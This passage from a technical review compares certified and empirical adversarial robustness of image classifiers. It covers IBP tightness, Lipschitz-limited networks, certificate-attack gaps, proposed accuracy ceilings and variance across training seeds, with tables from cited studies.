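Mao and colleagues measure the strength of the regularisation by propagation tightness, which is the half-width of the exact output range divided by the half-width that IBP computes. They calculate it for a linear approximation of the network around each input. For example, suppose a linear network has two hidden neurons, $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $h_2 = x_1 - x_2$, and outputs $h_1 + h_2$. The pixels $x_1$ and $x_2$ can each move by up to ε in either direction. The output equals $2x_1$, so its exact half-width is 2ε. IBP gives each hidden neuron a half-width of 2ε and adds the two to get 4ε, so the tightness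 is 0.5.

The loss comes from $x_2$, which reaches the output along one positive path and one negative path. A linear network has a tightness of 1 only if, for every pixel, all paths to the output have the same sign. A network that has to satisfy IBP must therefore largely avoid such cancellations, which limits what it can compute.

At small ε (0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10), among the training methods compared, lower tightness always came with higher certified accuracy, and the best networks had a tightness close to zero. At large ε (0.3 and 8/255), the relationship was unclear. Networks with similar tightness had quite different certified accuracies, and all had much higher tightness than the networks trained for a small ε.

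A plausible reason is that a precise verifier can make up for loose IBP bounds while the ball is small and the network has few unstable neurons. As the ball grows, the verifier eventually has too many cases to check, so training has to make the bounds tighter. In either case, a comparison that uses one regularisation strength for every ε will favour whichever method suits that strength.

### Networks with built-in Lipschitz limits

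A designer can also build the limit into the architecture instead of adding a penalty. The $\ell_\infty$-dist networks described earlier, which certify a radius of half the margin, are one example. SortNet generalises that design, and *LipNeXt* (2026) is a recent member of the wider family of Lipschitz-limited networks. Müller and colleagues compare SABR with published results for SortNet:

| Data set and ε | Certified, SABR | Certified, SortNet | Accuracy, SABR | Accuracy, SortNet |
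|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.4% | 93.4% | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 62.8% | 56.9% | 79.2% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.1% | 40.4% | 52.4% | 54.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 20.5% | 18.2% | 28.9% | 25.7% |

SortNet is five points ahead on CIFAR-10 at the larger ε and six points behind at the smaller one. Müller and colleagues point out that its guarantee also covers only one norm at a time.

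Here too, a certified radius depends on both the network's stability and the tightness of the bound. Half the margin equals the critical ε only if the margin can shrink at the maximum rate all the way to the decision boundary. If the network changes more slowly near an input than its Lipschitz limit allows, it is more stable there than the certificate shows. This calculation doesn't involve unstable neurons, so a longer time limit or more computing power can't improve it. Because the architecture is also different, the table compares whole designs and doesn't show what a Lipschitz limit would add to an ordinary network with weight decay.

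### Three checks

Repeating the certification with a complete verifier can help show whether a higher certificate reflects stability or ease of verification. Where the verifier finishes, $t$ is 1 for every model, so the certified radius depends only on the critical ε. If one regulariser leads under IBP but its lead shrinks or reverses under a complete verifier, part of the lead came from tighter bounds. If the lead persists and few inputs remain undecided, the model is more stable. The check fails where most inputs time out, as they did for three of the four large MNIST networks of Liu and colleagues. With a smaller ε or a smaller network, the verifier may decide more inputs.

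Running the same attack on every model helps separate stability from ease of verification. If one model's certified accuracy exceeds another's accuracy under attack, as with the cross-Lipschitz network of Croce and colleagues, the first model is more stable. More often it does not, but the direction in which each accuracy changes is still informative. If certified accuracy rises while accuracy under attack stays level or falls, as happened with pruning after adversarial training, the likely cause is a tighter certificate. This inference requires a strong attack, because a weak one makes a model look more stable than it is.

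One check is to count each model's unstable neurons at the ε of the test. If the counts are similar, a difference in the models' certificates is less likely to come from ease of verification. The count depends on the method used to bound the neurons' values. IBP's bounds are too wide, so it counts too many neurons as unstable. Mao and colleagues instead fed each network 50 noisy copies of an input and counted the neurons that switched, which can miss unstable neurons but can't overcount them. The two counts were very close for networks with certified training, but for other networks it is safer to report both.

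The number of unstable neurons alone can mislead, because Tsay's relaxation-gap penalty left all 75 neurons unstable and still made the problem about 270 times faster to solve. It helps to record, for each input, the verifier's lower bound on the margin and the smallest margin that an attack finds in the ball. The true minimum lies between these two values. Dividing their difference by the margin at the input makes it comparable between networks whose scores have different scales.

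## How far apart are certified and empirical robustness, and why?

Three gaps in robustness have different causes. The first is the certified–empirical gap, which is empirical robust accuracy minus certified accuracy for one model and one ε. The second is between the best certified models and the models that hold up best under attack. The third is between robustness inside an ε-ball and robustness to fog, blur or a change of camera, which neither proofs nor attacks within the ball measure.

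### Proof and attack on one model

Call the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and on which it is truly ε-stable its true robust accuracy. For the same images, norm and ε,

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{empirical robust accuracy}.$$

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, also note that certificates underestimate a classifier's robustness and attacks overestimate it. The gap consists of images that the model classifies correctly, but for which the attack failed and the verifier found no proof of robustness. A wide gap therefore reflects our uncertainty about the model's robustness and is not in itself a weakness of the model.

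Loose bounds can make the certified figure uninformative. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) trained a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 twice, once with adversarial training and once with IBP training, using $\varepsilon = 8/255$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. They attacked both networks with AutoAttack, a standard suite that combines gradient attacks with random search, and certified them with IBP. The adversarially trained network had 40.1% accuracy under attack and a certified accuracy of 0%. The IBP-trained network had 29.4% and 29.0%. The IBP-trained network's true robust accuracy is therefore between 29.0% and 29.4%, while the adversarially trained network's could be anywhere from 0% to 40.1%.

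A complete verifier removes the looseness but may run out of time. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports running one on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at $\varepsilon = 2/255$. The network kept 73.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the verifier certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports trying ten images on each of its adversarially trained networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and obtaining no proofs.

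Weak attacks widen the gap from above. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel by ε in one step, in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x), y)\big).$$

Networks trained on FGSM images can learn to resist only that single-step attack, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. In one of De Palma and colleagues' runs at 8/255, accuracy under a seven-step attack fell to almost zero about halfway through training, while accuracy under FGSM rose sharply. Anyone who tested that network only with FGSM would have found a wide gap between certified and empirical robustness and probably attributed it to the verifier.

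Reporting accuracy under attack next to certified accuracy helps even when the verifier is crude. In one of its comparisons, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) uses CROWN for the certificates and gives accuracy under attack as an upper limit on the accuracy that complete verification could certify.

### When do the two figures settle an order?

Suppose model A has a certified accuracy of 40% and an empirical robust accuracy of 80%, while model B has 60% and 70%. The two measures rank the models in opposite orders. Each model's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from its certified accuracy to its empirical robust accuracy, so A could be as much as 20 points ahead of B or 30 points behind.

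More work on B can't settle whether A or B is more robust, because B's whole range, 60% to 70%, lies inside A's. B would be more robust if a stronger attack brought A below 60%, and A would be more robust if a better verifier certified A on more than 70% of the images.

In general, the figures prove that B is more robust than A only if

$$\text{certified accuracy of B} \;>\; \text{empirical robust accuracy of A}.$$

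The difference between the two is then the smallest lead that B can have, provided both figures come from the same test images. De Palma reported a certified accuracy of 32.6% for one TinyImageNet network on the first 500 images, which is higher than the network's 32.3% accuracy under AutoAttack on the whole test set. A model's certified accuracy can't exceed its empirical robust accuracy on the same images, so the first 500 must be easier than average.

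The condition is strict, but some pairs of networks meet it. Melis and colleagues trained one MNIST network on attacked images and another with their own certified method, both for $\varepsilon = 0.3$. The first classified 93.83% of test images correctly under AutoAttack, and the verifier certified 93.98% for the second. The second is therefore more robust on this test set, by at least 15 images out of 10,000, even though the verifier proved almost nothing about the first. In another of their comparisons, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, one method had a certified accuracy of 35.60% and the other had an accuracy of 35.69% under attack. The certified accuracy is nine images too low to show which is more robust.

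### Do certificates and attacks rank training methods alike?

They can disagree completely. Melis and colleagues compared three methods that start from an adversarially trained network, the teacher, and use its outputs to guide a second network, the student, towards robustness that a verifier can prove. Their own method, AD-CERT, minimises

$$(1 - \alpha)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P_t(x)\,\|\,P_s(x_{\text{adv}})\big) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{IBP}}.$$

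The first term measures how far the student's class probabilities on the attacked image, $P_s(x_{\text{adv}})$, are from the teacher's on the original, $P_t(x)$. It gives the student's margin a finite target, whereas an ordinary adversarial loss keeps rewarding larger margins. If the teacher assigns 90% to one class and 5% to another, the term is smallest when the student's logits for those classes differ by $\ln 18$, about 2.9.

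RSLAD-CERT adds a term for the unaltered image. CC-Dist, which De Palma introduced, instead pulls the student's last hidden layer towards the teacher's. All three used the same teacher, library and verifier, α,β-CROWN:

| Data set and ε | Method | Accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.38% | 65.20% |
| | RSLAD-CERT | 79.87% | 68.27% | 64.36% |
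| | CC-Dist | 81.04% | 69.97% | 59.80% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.49% | 36.46% | 35.60% |
| | RSLAD-CERT | 53.95% | 36.50% | 35.19% |
| | CC-Dist | 54.32% | 35.69% | 34.55% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 41.38% | 30.68% | 27.68% |
| | RSLAD-CERT | 41.39% | 30.90% | 27.14% |
| | CC-Dist | 43.79% | 32.66% | 23.57% |

At 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, CC-Dist has the highest accuracy under attack and the lowest certified accuracy. In both cases, the interval between AD-CERT's certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack lies inside the CC-Dist interval, so the figures don't show which of the two networks is more robust.

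The attack figures seem easier to reproduce than the certified ones. Over six runs of CC-Dist at 2/255, De Palma obtained 70.6% accuracy under AutoAttack and 64.4% certified accuracy. Melis and colleagues came within a point of the AutoAttack figure, but their certified accuracy was almost five points lower. They attribute the difference mainly to the teacher. The two studies also used different verifiers, which might explain some of it.

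Rankings by certified and empirical accuracy agree fairly well among closely related methods. De Palma took four certified training methods, including SABR and MTL-IBP, and trained each with and without a teacher. Across the eight resulting versions, the rank correlation between mean accuracy under AutoAttack and mean certified accuracy is 0.81 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 0.90 on TinyImageNet. Adding a teacher raised both averages for every method in these two settings. The rankings no longer agree when an adversarially trained network is included, because it has the highest accuracy under attack but the lowest certified accuracy.

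This suggests that certified and empirical robustness will agree on how two regularisers compare when the resulting networks are about equally easy to verify, and not otherwise. They disagreed in the pruning experiments described earlier, where certified accuracy rose while accuracy under attack fell.

### The best certified models and the best models under attack

In Melis and colleagues' June 2026 comparison with earlier methods, AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with 65.1%. At 8/255, the Lipschitz-limited SortNet has the highest, with 40.4%, and the best ReLU network has 35.8%. De Palma notes that generated training images improve Lipschitz-limited networks, so certified accuracy at 8/255 can probably exceed 40.4%.

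For comparison, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* reported about 74% under AutoAttack at 8/255 in 2024, for a far larger network that also trained on generated images. That is a lead of some 34 points over SortNet. But those two networks differ in size, data and architecture as well as in training method. A fairer comparison holds the architecture fixed. These are the teachers and AD-CERT students of Melis and colleagues, all with seven convolutional layers:

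| Data set and ε | Teacher under attack | Student under attack | Student certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.97% | 98.55% | 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.83% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 72.41% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41.99% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 33.16% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

On the colour images, the student's certified accuracy is between five and seven points lower than the teacher's accuracy under attack. On MNIST at 0.3, there is no drop. At 8/255, the student's lower accuracy under attack accounts for 5.3 of the 6.2 points lost. The rest comes from images whose robustness was neither proved nor refuted, so a perfect verifier could recover less than one point. At 2/255, the two sources contribute almost equally.

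Ordinary accuracy suffers more. At 8/255 it falls from 73.6% for the teacher to 53.7% for the student.

Certified and empirical results are harder to compare on ImageNet because they use different norms. Randomised smoothing gives certificates in the $\ell_2$ norm, while tests under attack usually take $\varepsilon = 4/255$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. For a 2020 method that combines smoothing with adversarial training, *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) lists certified accuracy of 45.0% at an $\ell_2$ radius of 1 and 28.0% at a radius of 2. It notes that methods built on diffusion models (image generators that work by removing noise) do better.

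An $\ell_2$ certificate of radius $r$ covers an $\ell_\infty$ ball only up to radius $r/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of values in the input. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives the general conversion between any two norms. A standard ImageNet input has 150,528 values, so an $\ell_2$ radius of 2 covers an $\ell_\infty$ radius of only 1.3/255. Subtracting a certified figure for $\ell_2$ from an attack figure for $\ell_\infty$ is therefore meaningless, because the two come from different tests.

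De Palma provides a matched comparison on ImageNet images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, with perturbations of up to 1/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The teacher's accuracy under AutoAttack was 25.3%, and the CC-Dist networks had an average certified accuracy of 14.1%. Relative to the accuracies being compared, this gap is much wider than those in the table.

### Why certified models lag

One explanation is that loose bounds over-regularise the network, since training for narrow intervals limits what it can compute. In De Palma and colleagues' experiments at a perturbation radius of 8/255, ordinary accuracy was 77.1% after adversarial training with ten-step attacks and 39.4% after IBP training.

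Weakening the IBP term helps up to a point, as it did for SABR. When Melis and colleagues lowered its weight α on TinyImageNet from 0.05 to 0.0005, certified accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. Over-regularisation is therefore part of the cause, but removing the regularisation removes the certificates long before the network performs as well as its teacher.

Training with tighter relaxations has usually worked less well than training with IBP, even though tighter relaxations should require fewer compromises in the network for the same guarantee. Melis and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes this to optimisation, because the tighter bounds make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise. De Palma cites recent studies finding that tighter relaxations allow a network to represent more functions, so an optimiser that could handle them might narrow the gap.

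These limits concern training, not what a complete verifier can prove afterwards.

De Palma also suspects that ReLU networks are fundamentally limited at 8/255, where teachers did not significantly improve certified accuracy and Lipschitz-limited networks do much better. If so, the obstacle is specific to ReLU networks rather than inherent to certification. The evidence is indirect, though, because nobody has shown that a better ReLU network can't exist.

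Depth is also an obstacle to certified training. De Palma and colleagues measured the IBP loss of untrained networks on CIFAR-10 at 24/255 and found values of about $10^4$ for five convolutional layers, $9 \times 10^5$ for seven and $2 \times 10^{16}$ for an 18-layer residual network. Adversarial training works on deep networks without difficulty, but IBP training on them starts from bounds so wide that it often fails numerically. This may explain much of the 34-point gap between the largest adversarially trained networks and the certified ones.

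### Is there a ceiling on certified accuracy?

Zhang and Sun propose a limit that no training method could overcome. It rests on the Bayes error, the error rate of the best possible classifier when the input doesn't fully determine the label:

$$\beta = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[1 - \max_k P(y = k \mid x)\Big].$$

One example is a photograph that looks like a cat but could be the back of a dog. If such an image shows a cat 70% of the time, even the best classifier will be wrong about it 30% of the time.

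Requiring stability raises the lowest error a classifier can achieve, because each prediction then has to hold for a whole neighbourhood. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, with class 1 below zero and class 2 above. Without perturbations, a boundary at zero classifies every input correctly. With perturbations of up to ε = 0.1, every input within 0.1 of the boundary can cross it, so the classifier is both stable and correct on only 90% of inputs. Moving the boundary doesn't raise this percentage. Zhang and Sun model this effect by averaging the class probabilities over the ε-ball around each input, and find that the averaged distribution has a higher Bayes error than the original on every data set they tried.

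The paper derives an upper bound of 67.49% on certified accuracy for CIFAR-10 and compares it with the best published result of 2023, 62.84%. That result is SABR's at ε = 2/255, so the bound presumably refers to the same ε. AD-CERT has since reached 65.1%. If the bound is right, certified training on CIFAR-10 can gain at most about 2.4 more points at this ε.

There are reasons to doubt the bound. The argument for it does not depend on how a classifier is trained or verified, so it should hold for true robust accuracy as well. Melis and colleagues trained a student at 2/255 without the IBP term, and it kept 73.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. For the bound to hold, AutoAttack must have missed adversarial examples for at least 6% of the test images. The 74% that the scaling-law study reported at 8/255 is even harder to explain, since the bound shrinks as ε grows.

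AutoAttack misses some adversarial examples. But on the AD-CERT network at 8/255, the verifier proved nearly every image either robust or not, so AutoAttack can have missed adversarial examples for less than 1% of images. It may miss more on adversarially trained networks.

It seems at least as likely that the bound is too low. Nobody knows the true class probabilities of CIFAR-10 images, so any such bound relies on estimates. The actual images also allow higher robustness than the bound does. By the distances Risse and colleagues measured, no two CIFAR-10 images of different classes have overlapping balls even at 8/255. Some labels are doubtful, so there is surely a ceiling below 100%, but the 67.49% figure is weak evidence of where it lies.

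### When certified training helps against attacks

De Palma and colleagues found that, despite these costs, certified training does not always make networks worse under attack. The effect depends on ε, the network and the purpose of the tuning.

They had a reason to look for a benefit. Networks that train on multi-step attacks tend to be closer to linear around each image, and their IBP bounds are narrower than those of networks that train on single-step attacks. Perhaps narrowing the bounds directly would bring some of the same robustness for less computation. They tested two regularisers that do this. Exp-IBP multiplies powers of the adversarial and IBP losses:

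$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}^{\,1-\alpha} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{IBP}}^{\,\alpha}.$$

ForwAbs adds a cheaper penalty to the adversarial loss. It removes the minus signs from all the weights and passes the width of the ball through the network as if every ReLU were on:

$$\lambda \cdot 2\varepsilon \; \mathbf{1}^\top |W_n| \cdots |W_2|\,|W_1|\, \mathbf{1}.$$

This requires one extra pass through the network. A strong L1 penalty did not narrow the IBP bounds to a comparable degree, so small weights alone do not explain the benefit.

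These are results on CIFAR-10 for the seven-layer network after 160 epochs, averaged over five runs. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats small gradient steps and returns to the ball after each one, and N-FGSM is FGSM from a noisy starting point. Exp-IBP and ForwAbs trained on N-FGSM images:

| Training | Under AutoAttack, 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 | Accuracy, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 40.1% | 21.1% | 15.1% | 40.0% |
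| PGD, 5 steps | 37.3% | 18.2% | 11.5% | 49.3% |
| N-FGSM | 37.8% | 7.1% | 0.2% | 57.5% |
| ForwAbs | 37.9% | 17.6% | 14.4% | 30.2% |
| Exp-IBP | 38.4% | 20.7% | 14.8% | 23.0% |
| IBP alone | 29.4% | 21.7% | 16.7% | 23.5% |

Under attack, IBP alone is the worst method at 8/255, by about eight points. At 24/255 it is the best in the table, although it is trained without attacked images. Its certified accuracy there is 16.6%, above ten-step PGD's 15.1% accuracy under AutoAttack. This meets the condition for proving that IBP is more robust than PGD at that radius, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. At 16/255, IBP's average certified accuracy is also higher than PGD's accuracy under AutoAttack, 21.6% against 21.1%, but the intervals overlap.

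IBP training's advantage at 24/255 has little practical value. The trained model scores less than seven percentage points above the 10% that a constant classifier would get, and it misclassifies three quarters of the unaltered images.

More usefully, Exp-IBP and ForwAbs prevented catastrophic overfitting. N-FGSM alone collapsed at 24/255, and adding either penalty restored most of the accuracy that ten-step PGD achieves. On average, both penalties also beat five-step PGD at 24/255 on three architectures, and they came closest to ten-step PGD on the shallowest. They prevented the collapse on CIFAR-100 too, but did not match multi-step training. At 24/255, ten-step PGD kept 6.2% accuracy, and no certified method exceeded 4.3%. De Palma and colleagues attribute this gap to the larger number of classes, which makes narrow bounds more harmful to accuracy.

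The gap also depends on whether a network is tuned for certified accuracy or for accuracy under attack. At 8/255, Exp-IBP was most accurate under attack with α = 0.005, but IBP could certify none of that network's predictions. Networks from earlier work that were tuned for certified accuracy reached at most 36.5% under AutoAttack, two points lower. Choosing a penalty's strength by one measure and reporting the other will therefore understate what the penalty can achieve.

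The baseline's regulariser can also change the conclusion. Mao and colleagues reported that SABR and MTL-IBP slightly outperform multi-step adversarial training at 8/255, with 36.1% and 36.0% against 35.9%. Their adversarial baseline used an L1 penalty. De Palma and colleagues used weight decay instead, and even single-step N-FGSM reached 37.8% on the same architecture. The two studies also differ in other respects, such as the training schedule, so weight decay may not explain the whole difference. But a lead of 0.2 points over a baseline with one penalty doesn't establish a lead over adversarial training in general.

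### Corruptions and shifted data

Natural changes to an image are often large in the norms that certificates use. Brightening a photograph by 5% of the pixel range moves every pixel by almost 13/255, which is outside the usual $\ell_\infty$ balls for CIFAR-10. Shifting a handwritten digit by one pixel turns some black pixels white, a change of nearly the full pixel range. Cullen and colleagues make the same point about attacks that rotate or shift an image. A person barely notices such changes, but a certificate at 8/255 does not guarantee that the model's prediction will stay the same.

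Certificates cover some corruptions. An $\ell_\infty$ certificate of radius ε, for example, covers any sensor error that never exceeds ε per pixel. Randomised smoothing also measures tolerance to Gaussian noise, through the probability $p$ in its radius formula, but not to blur or fog.

The comparisons of regularisers discussed so far can't show whether certified models handle other corruptions better. *DREG* used corrupted data but no certificates, while Melis and colleagues and De Palma, in their main experiments, tested certified models only on clean and attacked images. The closest evidence is Hoffman and colleagues' test on USPS digits, where the Jacobian penalty did worse than weight decay. That test also involved no certificates, but its result doesn't support the idea that stability in a small ball carries over to new data.

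### Certificates and security

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates do not yet make deployed models secure, and that users who take the word "guarantee" at face value may be worse off. They object mainly that a certificate shows only how far an input is from a change of class, not whether the predicted class is right or whether someone has already altered the input.

For example, the two-pixel model from earlier predicts class 1 at $x = (0.8,\ 0.35)$, with a critical ε of 0.2 in the $\ell_2$ norm. An attacker who moves the input a distance of 0.4 straight across the boundary, to $(0.56,\ 0.67)$, changes the prediction to class 2, again with a critical ε of 0.2. A user who sees only the second input gets a valid certificate of the same size for the wrong answer.

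The objection applies only if the attacker can move that far. Distance is symmetric, so if the model is ε-stable at the input it receives, it gives the same class to every possible original within ε of that input. An attacker limited to 0.2 could not have changed the prediction here and produced an input with a certified radius of 0.2. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds when the attacker stays within the certified norm and distance, but they argue that real attackers have no reason to do so.

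They add that published certificates can help an attacker, because each one marks a region with no adversarial examples, which the attacker can then skip. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. These certificates also don't protect against other threats, such as backdoors planted during training or model theft.

Cullen and colleagues also consider two replies. One is that any certified improvement is an improvement, even if incomplete. They agree, but expect the language of guarantees to make users careless about other defences. The other is that certification is basic research for technical readers, who know its limits. They answer that people without that background will eventually rely on the claims. Both answers are predictions about how people behave, and the paper contains no measurements of that behaviour.

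Most of this argument concerns deployment. When researchers compare regularisers on a labelled test set, they know the true classes and nobody has tampered with the images, so a certified attack can't inflate the score. The objections about norms and distances still apply. Cullen and colleagues also cite studies that broadly found weight decay ineffective against adversarial examples, though earlier work had suggested it might help. These findings are compatible with the gains in certified accuracy from weight decay described earlier, because a penalty can enlarge the radius around many images and still leave it far smaller than the changes an attacker can make.

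## When is a certified difference between two regularisers larger than chance and error?

Most of the comparisons so far use one trained network per regulariser. A number called the seed determines the network's random initial weights and the random order of the training images, so training with the same regulariser and a new seed produces a different network with a different certified accuracy. Before attributing a gap in certified accuracy to the regulariser, we need to know how large a gap a change of seed alone can produce.

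### Ten networks that differ only in the seed

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small residual networks on MNIST, and ten more to recognise frost in pictures of the surface of Mars. Within each group, only the seed differed. All the networks had four layers and used weight decay, and training stopped once test accuracy reached 99.4% on MNIST or 84% on the Mars pictures. Le and Cao then ran α,β-CROWN on 100 test images per network, for up to five minutes each, and counted the images proved ε-stable in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. They also counted the proofs in each half of the 100 images and correlated the two counts across the ten networks:

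| Images | ε | Mean share proved | Standard deviation | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 | 0.989 |
| | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 | 0.986 |
| | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 | 0.966 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 | 0.834 |
| | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 | 0.416 |
| | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 | 0.311 |
| | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 | 0.455 |
| | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 | 0.576 |
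| | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 | 0.733 |

At ε = 0.007, the best and worst MNIST networks were 83 points apart. The standard deviation across networks was 28.9 points, the same as for random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 100. The accuracy of these networks varied by only 0.057 points, so the spread can't be detected from accuracy.

The networks differ less in certified radius than in these scores. Between ε = 0.006 and 0.008, the mean share of proofs falls by about 30 points for every 0.001 increase in ε. A standard deviation of 28.9 points therefore corresponds to a shift of roughly 0.001 in ε, or 14% of 0.007. The same calculation for the Mars networks at ε = 0.0006 gives 17%. By this rough estimate, a new seed changes the certified radii by a similar proportion on both data sets. The MNIST scores vary more because most of the certified radii lie close to 0.007, so a small change moves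 many images across the threshold.

Some of the spread may come from training length. A network that reaches 99.4% late trains for longer, and Abuduweili and Liu found that certified accuracy declines late in training. The verifier may also contribute. The ordinary MNIST networks of Bosman and colleagues had a mean critical ε of 0.03 to 0.07, several times the values tested here, so many unproved images may have been undecided. Le and Cao report only the number of proofs, without separating counterexamples from timeouts.

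The correlations between halves show whether a seed that does well on some images also does well on others, and on MNIST it does. Le and Cao conclude from the weaker correlations on the Mars pictures that choosing the best seed after verification may not produce a better model. They may be right, but ten networks are too few to measure such a correlation well. The 95% interval around 0.311 runs from about −0.4 to 0.8.

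### Is the spread larger than published gains?

Le and Cao collected the largest improvement in certified robustness reported in each of eleven papers. These gains range from 2.0 to 9.85 points, and according to Le and Cao, none of the papers gives confidence intervals. The deviations of 28.9 points on MNIST and 11.8 on the Mars pictures exceed all eleven gains. A chi-square test leaves little doubt that the MNIST deviation is larger. The deviation for the Mars networks is significantly larger than the second-highest gain, 8.5 points (p = 0.046), but not significantly larger than the highest, 9.85 points (p = 0.17).

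The Mars figure is the largest of six deviations, and the test does not correct for selecting it. The other five deviations are between 4.9 and 6.3 points, and five of the eleven gains are larger than 6.3 points.

A more serious problem is that the comparison is between different kinds of network. The eleven papers include those on SABR, the $\ell_\infty$-dist networks and LipNeXt, all designed to make certificates easier to obtain. Le and Cao did not train their networks for certification, and they tested them at values of ε where the share of proofs drops from high to low. To judge the published gains, we need to know how much results vary between seeds for networks trained for certification.

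*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) provides some. It trained four networks with IBP at ten seeds each and certified them at ε = 0.3:

| Data | Network | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected | 65.0% | 74.0% | 70.7% | 2.45 |
| MNIST | Convolutional | 85.0% | 86.8% | 86.1% | 0.56 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fully connected | 38.8% | 45.0% | 41.5% | 1.82 |
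| Fashion-MNIST | Convolutional | 50.0% | 52.2% | 51.3% | 0.86 |

Mao and colleagues ran six certified training methods with three seeds each on five benchmarks and found standard deviations between 0.03 and 0.68 points. Randomised smoothing also seems fairly consistent. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021), which studies a variant whose noise level depends on the input, trained nine CIFAR-10 models at each of three noise levels. Accuracy on unperturbed images had a standard deviation between 0.4 and 1.9 points, and the certified accuracy curves seemed less scattered at large radii.

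Compared with deviations of this size, most of the eleven gains look too large to be chance. Le and Cao's claim therefore does not hold for certified training in general, although their call for confidence intervals is sound. Small differences can still depend on the seed. These are the certified accuracies of Mao and colleagues on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, from their main results and from the three-seed runs:

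| Training | Main result | Mean of three seeds | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 35.28% | 34.99% | 0.28 |
| CROWN-IBP | 32.59% | 32.49% | 0.18 |
| SABR | 35.34% | 34.97% | 0.62 |
| TAPS | 35.25% | 34.89% | 0.40 |
| STAPS | 35.11% | 35.32% | 0.25 |
| MTL-IBP | 35.41% | 35.23% | 0.18 |

STAPS moves from fifth place to first, and only CROWN-IBP's last place is clear. At 2/255, by contrast, MTL-IBP leads IBP by 8.7 points on average, about 19 times the standard error of that difference.

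Le and Cao's study is the more relevant warning for a comparison of weight decay with dropout, because it used ordinary networks with weight decay and no robust training, as such a comparison would.

### How many seeds are enough?

Suppose that certified accuracy has standard deviation $s$ across seeds, and that the regularisers truly differ by Δ. The usual formula for the number of seeds per regulariser is

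$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, s^2}{\Delta^2} \approx 15.7\, \frac{s^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

The value 1.96 sets the test at the 5% level, and 0.84 gives it 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a difference of Δ if it exists. The factor of 2 is there because both averages are uncertain. These are the results for some of the deviations above, and for 5 points as a round figure:

| Standard deviation | Seeds to detect 5 points | Seeds to detect 1 point |
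|---|---|---|
| 28.9 | 524 | 13,111 |
| 11.8 | 87 | 2,186 |
| 5 | 16 | 392 |
| 2.45 | 4 | 94 |
| 0.56 | 2 | 5 |

(The formula gives less than one seed for the last entry in the middle column, but measuring the spread takes at least two. For very small samples it is slightly too optimistic.)

With 524 seeds, two regularisers and 100 images per network, verification could take up to a year on one machine at five minutes per image. But on the steep part of the MNIST curve, a difference of 5 percentage points reflects only about a 2.4% change in the certified radius. If a regulariser enlarged every radius by 10%, the share of proofs at ε = 0.007 would rise by roughly 21 points, which 30 seeds would be enough to detect. Comparing average radii does not depend on the slope of the curve, but it requires a search for each radius.

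When an experiment trains only one network per setting, the standard error of the difference between two settings is $\sqrt{2}\,s$, where $s$ is the standard deviation across seeds. Abuduweili and Liu reported a rise from 58.3% to 84.1% with strong weight decay. If their networks varied as much as Le and Cao's at ε = 0.007, the standard error would be 41 points and the rise could easily be chance. If they varied as much as the IBP-trained fully connected network, whose standard deviation was 2.45 points, the standard error would be 3.5 points and the rise would be more than seven times as large. Neither kind of network matches theirs, so the true standard error is unknown.

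*On the Paradox of Certified Training* used an L1 penalty in its main experiments and replaced it with L2 in a follow-up. For IBP on MNIST, certified accuracy fell from 74.0% to 71.0% on the fully connected network and from 86.8% to 85.8% on the convolutional one. These differences are 0.9 and 1.3 times the standard error for two single runs. Across six training methods and both networks, L1 was ahead in eight cases and L2 in three, with one tie, which is too even a split to favour L1.

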